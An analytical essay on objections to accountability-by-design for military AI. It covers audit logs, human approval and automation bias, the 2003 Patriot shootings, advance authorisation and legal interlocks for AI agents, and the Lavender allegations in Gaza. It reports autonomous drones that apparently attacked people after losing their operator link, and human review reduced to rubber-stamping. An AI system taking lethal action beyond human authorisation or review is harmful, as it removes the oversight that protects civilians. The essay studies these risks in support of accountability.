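# Objections to accountability-by-design for military AI, and the responses to them

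## What accountability-by-design means

Accountability-by-design is the proposal that armed forces build, buy and field artificial intelligence (AI) so that particular people can later answer for what it does. Its supporters want commanders and engineers to set limits on a system in advance, keep records of its behaviour, leave real decisions to people, name someone responsible for each part of the system, and give investigators access when something goes wrong. The proposal covers weapons that select and attack targets themselves and software that recommends targets to a person who decides. Versions of it appear in US policy and in the work of an international commission. Some critics think it achieves too little, while others think it is too burdensome.

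### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" is a vague term. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, likened it to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition that people could check against the facts. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition also works well for armies. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a superior, an auditor, a parliament or, more loosely, a journalist.

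Several things that are often called accountability fail this test. An army that publishes figures on its air strikes is transparent, but nobody in particular has to question the figures, so Bovens considers this only a precondition of accountability. Orders, regulations and budgets are means of control, because they direct conduct, often beforehand. An officer who briefs a committee that can do nothing about the answers has only supplied information. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. They need not be punishments or come from the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can still report to a parliament that has power over a minister.

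If accountability happens between people, after the event, then nobody can install it in a machine, which is slightly awkward for a proposal with "by design" in its name. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly restatement, allows that a forum may watch an actor at work and that policymakers may anticipate being held to account, but it still places accountability basically after the fact. Designers can build the conditions for accountability, but people may not use them, and much of the dispute is about how much the conditions are worth in that case.

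Accountability is also easy to confuse with moral responsibility, criminal guilt and liability. *Responsible by Design* (2025) carefully distinguishes these terms for military purposes. It comes from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. The commission treats responsibility as the broad term and distinguishes several concepts within it. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise. Criminal guilt requires proof of a mental state as well as an act, even when AI is used. Liability is a duty to compensate for damage. A state is also legally responsible for breaches of international law that are attributable to it, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime.

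Accountability, the duty to explain oneself to someone who can act on the answer, can occur separately from all of these. A commander who gives a full account of a strike and satisfies the forum that she did nothing wrong has been accountable, though she is blameless. Another may commit a crime that no forum ever hears about, and so never have to account for it. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs but no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. Even in such cases, someone may still have to account for the harm.

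### The systems and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensors detect an enemy radar, then dives on it. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. This vocabulary is not fully settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push to integrate AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

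A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can stop it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles in April that describe human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" fits a weapon that flies beyond the reach of any operator. The human role is then advance authorisation, a decision made before the operation that fixes the targets, area, time and conditions within which the system may act.

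The standard that a forum would apply to an attack comes mostly from international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

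The words "expected", "anticipates" and "feasible" mean that a forum has to judge people on what they knew or could have found out at the time, so a civilian's death does not by itself prove a violation. Evidence of what information the attackers had is therefore very valuable, and this is the main legal reason for wanting systems that keep such evidence.

### Six steps

Accountability in Bovens's sense for an attack that involves AI depends on six steps: setting limits before use, keeping a record, having a human make a real decision, giving a forum access, determining who is answerable, and imposing consequences. Engineers can do a lot about the early steps but very little about the late ones.

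**Limits.** Commanders and lawyers have to decide where, when and against what a system may act. Engineers can then turn the decision into map boundaries, time-outs, lists of permitted target types, or a check that stops the system from working from stale data. GC REAIM describes one such technique, "enveloping", which is inspired by aviation safety mechanisms and confines the system to a predefined "moral operational design domain". In Bovens's terms a limit is control rather than accountability, but it belongs in the chain because a forum needs an established standard to judge conduct against.

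**The record** is usually an audit log, which time-stamps a system's inputs, outputs, software version and human decisions. GC REAIM's longer list includes model settings, training and validation data, software patches and the points at which people intervened. Recording all this is ordinary engineering, though it uses bandwidth, computing and storage. An institution still has to require the log, keep it for long enough, and stop the people under investigation from editing it.

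**A real human decision.** An approval button does not guarantee that anyone thinks before pressing it. A good interface helps by showing how uncertain a recommendation is and how old its data are. GC REAIM describes "defeaters", signals or outside evidence that give an operator grounds to question or override an output. The organisation has to provide training, time and the authority to refuse, as well as any defence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

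**Access for a forum.** Engineers can make logs readable, exportable and hard to tamper with, but the right to read them depends on legal powers, security clearances and contracts that oblige suppliers to cooperate. It also matters which forum has access, because a court tests legality while an auditor may care mainly about efficiency. Bovens calls the difficulty an actor faces in answering to forums with different criteria the "problem of many eyes".

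**A finding about who is answerable.** The forum faces the opposite difficulty, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". Policies pass through so many committees and desks that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. Bovens distinguishes four ways a forum can respond: hold the organisation to account as a whole, start with the person at the top, make any one member answer for everyone, or judge individuals by what each contributed. He finds the last the fairest, and it also needs the most evidence. A log that names who gave each approval helps. GC REAIM recommends a formal map of roles across a system's whole life, so that responsibility does not diffuse among them. Somebody must still weigh the contributions.

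Engineering can do almost nothing to impose consequences beyond making it possible to patch a system or switch it off. Disciplining or prosecuting people, paying compensation, cancelling a contract and rewriting a rule all require someone with the authority and the will to act.

The steps depend on one another, so small weaknesses compound. If each step held nine times in ten and failures were independent, all six would hold in about 53 per cent of cases. Real failures are not independent, since secrecy can spoil access, findings and consequences together, and witnesses can sometimes make up for a poor log. The figure is therefore only an illustration, but the compounding explains why a critic can seriously damage the proposal without refuting all of it.

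### Three documents

An early American version of the idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress in March 2021. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) set out the practices behind the commission's recommendations. Their central example is a soldier whose use of an AI-enabled weapon results in a violation of the law of war. They argue that an investigating body or military tribunal should be able to re-create what happened from audit trails and other documents, and that without policies requiring the necessary technology, proper accountability would be "elusive if not impossible". They concede that this raises the cost of building systems and call it a necessary investment.

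The same text contains some of the doubts that critics later raised. Horvitz and colleagues warn designers against relying on humans in the loop as a failsafe, because people often habitually confirm machine results without scrutiny. They recommend auditing the human and the AI as a pair. They also want agencies to document who answers for buying, authorising, operating and maintaining a system, and by what mechanism. They acknowledge that no external oversight body specific to AI in national security existed at the time. The document gives much more detail about records and named people than about the forum that is supposed to use this information.

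GC REAIM's September 2025 report applies the idea to the whole life of a system and calls it "responsibility by design". This means building legal and ethical compliance into both the technology and the institutions that use it, from the earliest stage of development. Beyond role maps and audit trails, the commissioners recommend incident reporting, legal audits after deployment, and documentation of what a commander intended a system to do. They think that weapons reviews, in which a state examines whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, may not be enough on their own now that industry does so much of the development.

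One of the report's guiding principles is hard to reconcile with the rest. The commissioners write that engineers must build AI systems so that ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions "remains with human operators". But operators are the last of many people involved, and elsewhere the commissioners warn against leaving risks to end users who may have little capacity to fix systemic flaws. Read alone, the principle could be used to justify blaming whoever was operating the system. The role map is the better guide to what the report recommends, since it also includes developers, buyers and commanders.

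Both of these documents are advice, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems, is binding policy inside the department. It replaced a 2012 directive and kept its best-known sentence, which requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing. A Department of Defense summary adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Certain autonomous weapons also need an additional senior review before formal development. Army Recognition reports that the 2023 text clarified which ones, and quotes an official calling the update "a clarification, not a major change".

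The Pentagon did not use the occasion to define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint. Leaving the word open has some merit, because a naval gun that must react to an incoming missile faster than any person can requires a different amount of human attention from a drone over a city. But an undefined standard gives an inspector little help in judging whether an officer exercised enough judgement.

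The directive's reach is also limited. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been heavily involved in American drone strikes in other countries. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it arguably does not cover software that only recommends targets and is not part of a weapon.

In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum from early that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Spanish version of the Bloomberg story in Formosa Deportiva. No new directive appears to have become public by the autumn, so the 2023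 text is the latest one that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may still have revised it privately, since it approved its new targeting principles in April without telling anyone outside.

### An invented case

This fictional case is deliberately simple. An army uses a decision-support system that searches satellite images and intercepted signals for weapons stores. The system nominates a building on the edge of a town as a target and gives it a score of 91 per cent. The image behind the score is nine weeks old, and since it was taken the fighters have left and displaced families have moved in. The officer on duty sees the score and approves the target after forty seconds. An aircraft destroys the building, killing eleven civilians.

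The army's rules for the tool said that imagery should be "recent", but nobody defined that as a number of days. Had the lawyers settled on fourteen days, engineers could have made the software reject the image, and the officer would never have been shown the building. The log records the image's identity, the software version, the score and the time of approval, so investigators can quickly establish that the picture was old. However, it doesn't record what the screen displayed. The image's date was in a side panel that the officer could have opened, and investigators can't tell from the log whether she did.

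It is harder to say whether she made a real decision. The rule of precautions obliged her to do what was feasible to verify the target, and opening a panel is feasible. But if she had sixty nominations to clear that hour, and nobody had taught her that the panel mattered, she seems less solely responsible for the failure.

The engineers do not control what happens next. The army's inspector can read the log, but a legislative committee may get only a summary, the families will probably get nothing, and the company that built the model may refuse to discuss how it produces a score. Even an inspector who sees everything has to consider several parties who may be responsible: the officer, the commander who set the pace, the official who accepted an interface that made the date hard to find, the designers who put it there, and the unit that should have supplied newer images. None of them meant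 to kill civilians, which makes a criminal conviction difficult, but all of them could have to explain their actions to someone. The consequences might be a reprimand, payments to the families, a fourteen-day rule, or the withdrawal of the tool. If no finding could lead to any of these, the inquiry would only provide information and would not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

Suppose instead that the weapon is autonomous. In the morning, the officer authorises a munition to attack weapons stores in a marked district until nightfall, with the same old images as its reference. Nobody approves the attack on the building itself, so a forum would examine the advance authorisation. The officer's duty to check the images now arises hours before any target exists.

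### Insufficient, impractical or harmful

Some critics think accountability-by-design is insufficient. They argue that even if the army in the case fixed every step, approval would still become a formality, or the log would not show why the model scored the building as it did, or nobody would deserve the blame, or nobody would act on the inspector's report. Others think the approach is impractical because there is no time in combat to read side panels and armies will not open classified systems to outsiders. A third group thinks it is harmful. Some of them argue that the checks slow down a force whose rivals do without them, and others that good records and named officers make weapons that no one should build seem respectable.

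Critics who find the safeguards too weak usually want stricter ones or a ban, while those who find them unworkable want fewer. The fourteen-day limit on the age of images would have saved the families in the building, but it would also hold back an attack on a real weapons store if clouds had hidden the site for three weeks.

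## Speed in combat

Critics who call accountability-by-design impractical have their strongest case when people have only seconds to act, because any check that takes up some of those seconds can get someone killed. A crew under missile attack faces this problem. The officer in the invented case did not, because her target was a building that would still be there in an hour, and she could have taken that long instead of approving it after forty seconds.

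In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take a direct part in it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, holds this view though he has become less optimistic about automation over more than 35 years of work with Patriot and other air and missile defence systems. Class slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give Iraq's Al Samoud missile a flight time of three to four minutes, in which a crew had to detect, identify and intercept it. The slides put the deaths from failing to fire at a real missile in the thousands, and those from shooting down a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. These are rough classroom figures, but anyone who accepts them will want crews to fire when in doubt.

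An enemy can also exploit a requirement for human approval by sending more drones than the operators have time to approve, or by jamming the link between operator and weapon. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who control each shot, or who merely supervise too closely. A critic can therefore admit that a fast system will sometimes hit the wrong thing, and still argue that more people would die with a slower system that keeps better records, including civilians in the cities it defends.

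### The new doctrine and the strikes on Iran

The Pentagon has accepted part of this argument. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, it foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. According to NDTV, it also wrote in a new chapter on the future of targeting that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not authorise anyone to field such a system. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

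The drafters also wrote that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they did not supply those guidelines. They warned against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and they kept commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever tools they use. If the forecast comes true, a commander will be responsible for the timing of attacks that nobody individually decided on.

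The pace of strikes in the war with Iran is weak evidence that this future has arrived, because an air force can drop bombs quickly on targets that people spent a long time choosing. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is roughly one target every 86 seconds. But Caine also said, as Sentinel Assam reported, that the campaign followed months and in some cases years of planning against this particular set of targets. Planners therefore had time to examine many of the targets individually, whether or not they did so.

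It isn't clear how much AI contributed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI tools turned processes that used to take hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. He didn't name the tools. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) cites reports that the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude. Maven, at least, was already in use in every regional command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). These public statements don't establish how many targets software nominated or how long anyone spent checking them.

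The later weeks may be a harder test than the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, or about 350 a day. Once an air force has worked through the list it prepared in peacetime, it has to find new targets during the fighting, when there is less time to examine each one. Even so, commanders largely choose the pace of an offensive like this, while a missile crew often can't choose its pace. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that it comes down to how fast you choose to "run with scissors", or can avoid doing so.

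### A time budget

Critics who object to "adding a check" may mean writing a log entry, having software test an action against a rule, or asking a person, which takes thousands of times as long as testing a rule.

Engineers have timed rule checks in AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks for someone. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), checking an action against a 32-clause policy took 5 to 15 microseconds on average over 20,000 runs. The checks in *AgentWall* (2026) were slower, averaging 198 microseconds with a maximum of 745, in a test of only a handful of actions. Neither system is a weapon, and a weapon's computer might be slower. But even if each check took a hundred times AgentWall's maximum, thirty checks would take about two seconds.

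Some checks need more than a simple rule. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) estimates that comparing the meaning of an action with that of an instruction may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds each, thirty such checks would take nine seconds, which is not trivial.

Logging need not delay an action, although the time it takes to write an entry depends on the storage and on how the system signs the entry to make tampering detectable. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* describes a system that enforces a decision immediately and produces the signed record separately. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), the component that checks an action also emits a signed, time-stamped record of the result. A munition that explodes before sending its record destroys the record, so engineers would have to make it transmit at least a short entry before the attack.

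Suppose a radar detects an attack drone 2 kilometres from a base, approaching at 50 metres per second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. Tracking takes 5 of those and interception 15, which leaves 20 seconds for everything else. The table compares one drone with a swarm of thirty that arrives at once, and assumes that a single operator confirms each target in turn. It uses AgentWall's maximum time for the rule check and assumed times for the log entry and the human confirmation.

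| Step | One drone | Thirty drones, one after another | Fits in 20 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check, 0.745 milliseconds each | under 0.001 seconds | 0.02 seconds | Yes, for both |
| Log entry, 10 milliseconds each | 0.01 seconds | 0.3 seconds | Yes, for both |
| Human confirmation, 8 seconds each | 8 seconds | 240 seconds | Only for one drone |

One operator could confirm two drones in the time available. To confirm all thirty individually, the base would need fifteen operators working at once, or a radar that could detect the swarm 13 kilometres away. If the drones flew faster, at 80 metres per second, only 5 seconds would remain after allowing for tracking and interception. That is too short for an operator to confirm even one drone, though still ample for the rule check and the log entry.

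The objection is therefore a sound argument against requiring individual human approval in some engagements, but not against keeping logs or automated limits.

### Deciding in advance

Supporters of accountability-by-design can reply that the human decision should happen earlier, when there is time for it. Before a shift begins, the base commander might authorise the defences to attack, for the next six hours, any object that is within 2 kilometres of the base, is flying towards it faster than 30 metres per second, and is not on the list of friendly flights. Software would test each object against those conditions and log the result at the same time. If the radar picked up an ambiguous object far enough away to allow time for a decision, an operator would decide whether to fire. If a friendly helicopter took off, the system would stop firing in the helicopter's sector until someone authorised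 it to resume.

This may well be a better human decision than the one it replaces. The commander can spend an hour on it with a lawyer, while an operator with eight seconds may accept whatever the machine proposes. Afterwards, an inspector can also examine the radius, the speed and the six hours that a named officer chose. The commander remains responsible hours after making the decision. The legal experts in CNN's story on KTVZ said that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

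The drawback is that the commander approves a class of objects without seeing any of them. That is reasonable if almost everything in the class is hostile, as is likely for objects that fly fast and low towards a military base in wartime and are not on a list of friendly flights. It is harder to justify for vehicles driving through a town, since many of them are harmless.

### Legal checks at machine speed

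In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose a detailed way to carry out such a decision. Their architecture is mainly for commercial AI agents, but the paper has a section on defence. A planner writes a mission plan in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs of the plan with rules that software can execute. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and who must receive notice. The officer who approves the plan is recorded as the person who set its scope.

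A separate component, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal interlock, then checks each act against the rules before the system carries it out. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a control system elsewhere. It records the rule and version it applied, the verdict and the time. Machine-learning components can make the result stricter, by denying or escalating an act, but they cannot turn a denial into permission. The rules can run on dedicated hardware inside a vehicle, so they still work when the radio link fails, and the vehicle's authority to act ends when it reaches the limits set in the plan. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains.

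A design like this could enforce a lot of the law of targeting at machine speed. Software can test whether a drone is inside a boundary, whether its authority has expired, or whether an image is less than fourteen days old. It can't test proportionality in the same way, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. Blycha and colleagues themselves cite Australian commentators who think that programmers can easily code only prescriptive rules, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. Their design sends any uncoded rule either to software that interprets its text or to a responsible person.

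A commander can set a rule to stand in for a proportionality judgement, such as a ban on attacking when sensors detect more than a certain number of people nearby. Blycha and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement at the speed of the system. That description is slightly overstated, because the system applies a rule that the commander thought sensible some hours earlier. If the target has since lost most of its military value, harm that seemed acceptable in the morning may be excessive by the afternoon, but the rule will still permit the attack.

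Escalation also brings back the original problem, because the operator needs eight seconds and a working radio link, and the system may have neither. Designers then have to choose a default. Holding fire is usually right for a weapon searching for targets, but a battery with a missile coming towards it may be hit if it holds fire. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions, so their architecture is best treated as a promising design that still has to be validated in combat conditions.

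### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The record of Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq only partly supports the critics' assumption that firing faster makes a defence more effective. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriot units also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Two of the eleven engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft, an 18 per cent rate that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, called unacceptable.

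The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired, believing they were defending themselves. A minister, Caplin (2004), told the British Parliament that there was no single cause and that the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment had contributed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because its flight path was changing. But they couldn't have known that, and if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

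After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted to check again before anything fired, so they kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare the launchers, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead. The added check failed because it depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, which mode the system was in.

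Firing quickly was more dangerous over Iraq than it would be in a mass missile attack, because so many friendly aircraft were in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements. If a system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that always fired at once would be very effective against missiles but would also shoot down several friendly aircraft.

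Slowing down firing decisions did not work either. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley says that missile engagements are often too short to get authorisation, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight".

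Some of the best remedies would have taken no time during combat. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too generic and should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. People had set both the criteria and the rules long before the Tornado appeared on a screen. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification equipment and safe return corridors for aircraft, as well as more control for operators.

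American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that CENTCOM's investigators found the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and that nobody was charged or disciplined. If the crew followed the procedures, the people who most needed to explain themselves were those who wrote the procedures and approved the criteria. Advance authorisation places even more responsibility on such people, so an army that relies on it has to be willing to question them.

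### Where the objection survives

The Tornado was shot down under a broad authorisation. The Patriot crew had permission to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and the computer's criteria for identifying those missiles were wide enough to include a friendly jet coming in to land. An authorisation to attack "military vehicles" in a district would have the same weakness, because the broader the category, the less the commander has decided about any particular target.

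Long missions make this worse. In the autonomous version of the invented case, the officer's morning authorisation covers a district until nightfall. If the district measures 10 kilometres by 10 and the mission lasts twelve hours, the authorisation covers about eight times the area of the base's defensive circle for twice as long, and people live in the district. Families may move into a building at noon. The duty to call off an attack will not protect them if the munition's sensors cannot recognise a family and no person is watching.

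Weapons like this may already be in use. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, researcher Ayeza Areej cites a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers. She also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and apparently had no antenna for contacting an operator. If these accounts are right, no person made any decision about the attacks after the drones were launched.

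Areej worries most about weapons that keep learning after deployment, because testers can certify only the version they tested. Blycha and colleagues would withdraw a system's authority after an unauthorised learning update, but a weapon that has lost its link cannot receive the withdrawal until the link returns.

Armies can shorten the time an authorisation lasts, or make the weapon return if nobody renews the authorisation. These limits make the weapon less effective. If a munition's authorisation expires after two hours, it will not attack a missile launcher that comes out of a shed in the third hour. A commander who wants to destroy that launcher has to let the munition keep searching, possibly over a district that nobody has looked at since the morning.

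## Human approval as a formality

Requiring human approval for each attack may achieve very little, even when an army has plenty of time to get it. An officer who must approve every target but has no good way to check them will probably approve almost all of them, so the army gets her signature without her judgement. Some critics think this is worse than having no approval at all, because when an attack goes wrong, investigators can blame the officer who signed and may not investigate the people who built the software, bought it or set the pace of attacks.

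Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, calls this second problem a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the system's reputation. John Naughton's column in The Observer lists some of Elish's cases, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. An army that adds an approval button with good intentions could still create a moral crumple zone if the officer who presses it has sixty nominations to clear in an hour.

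### The catch rate

Whether approval is a formality depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of the machine's mistakes that she stops. Suppose a decision-support system nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors lets seven through, while one who catches 60 per cent lets four through. If the army attacks every approved target, the first reviewer's approvals will lead to three more mistaken attacks.

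An inspector may be unable to tell these reviewers apart. Suppose the weaker one also rejects three perfectly good nominations.

| | Catches 30% of errors | Catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 3 | 6 |
| Good nominations rejected | 3 | 0 |
| Total rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Total approved | 94 | 94 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 7 | 4 |

The approval log contains only totals, names and times, so it looks the same in both cases. Even if the totals differed, an inspector who didn't know how many nominations were wrong couldn't tell whether a reviewer who rejected few was careless or had received a good batch. The time spent on each target is a slightly better clue, but an officer can spend five minutes looking at the wrong thing.

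### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong output. An officer who approves a target that the system wrongly nominated makes an error of commission.

More reliable machines can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review of the research, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers improve the system in the example until only one nomination in 100 is wrong, and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30 per cent of mistakes instead of 60. The army is still better off, with an average of 0.7 mistaken approvals per 100 nominations instead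 of four. But the reviewer now prevents only 0.3 mistakes per 100, down from six. The claim that human review adds little therefore becomes more plausible as the software improves.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a national security setting, a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Overall, participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion.

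In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than chance, so those who were guessing may have been sensible to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence about who listens to AI than about how often reviewers approve its errors.

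In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to check three features (the taper of the wings, the shape of their tips and the shape of the tail). The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer themselves.

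The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds when the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions.

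This is encouraging because it suggests that military reviewers need not be gullible. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference, though they can't show that it does. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI.

The study also does not show that cadets catch 92 per cent of errors. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then saw the AI make the same mistake had no reason to switch, so the researchers would not have counted this as following bad advice. A similar problem probably affects their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received AI advice in about 524 easy rounds. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in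 which the AI agreed with the cadet, where keeping the original answer did not mean rejecting the advice.

The order matters even more, because every participant answered before seeing the AI's answer, whereas an officer clearing a list of nominations sees the machine's answer first. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show how the cadets would have done as approvers.

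### Lavender

The best-known allegation of approval without judgement comes from the war in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The investigation's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

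A senior officer, whom the reporters call B., described spending about 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The only check was whether the target was a man, because the army assumed that a female target must be an error. An assessment of the likely harm to civilians still followed.

If this is accurate, giving officers more than 20 seconds would not have fixed the problem. B. said that a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to his son or brother. An officer who listens for a male voice will not catch that mistake, even in an hour. The check could have caught every woman on the list but none of the civilian men.

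The Israeli military (IDF) denies the central claims. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation only partly supports either side's account. Its sources described Lavender as software that gives people a score, which contradicts the IDF. But they said that vetting recommended targets took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than B.'s 20 seconds. They also said that the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the *Post* that poorly trained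 colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

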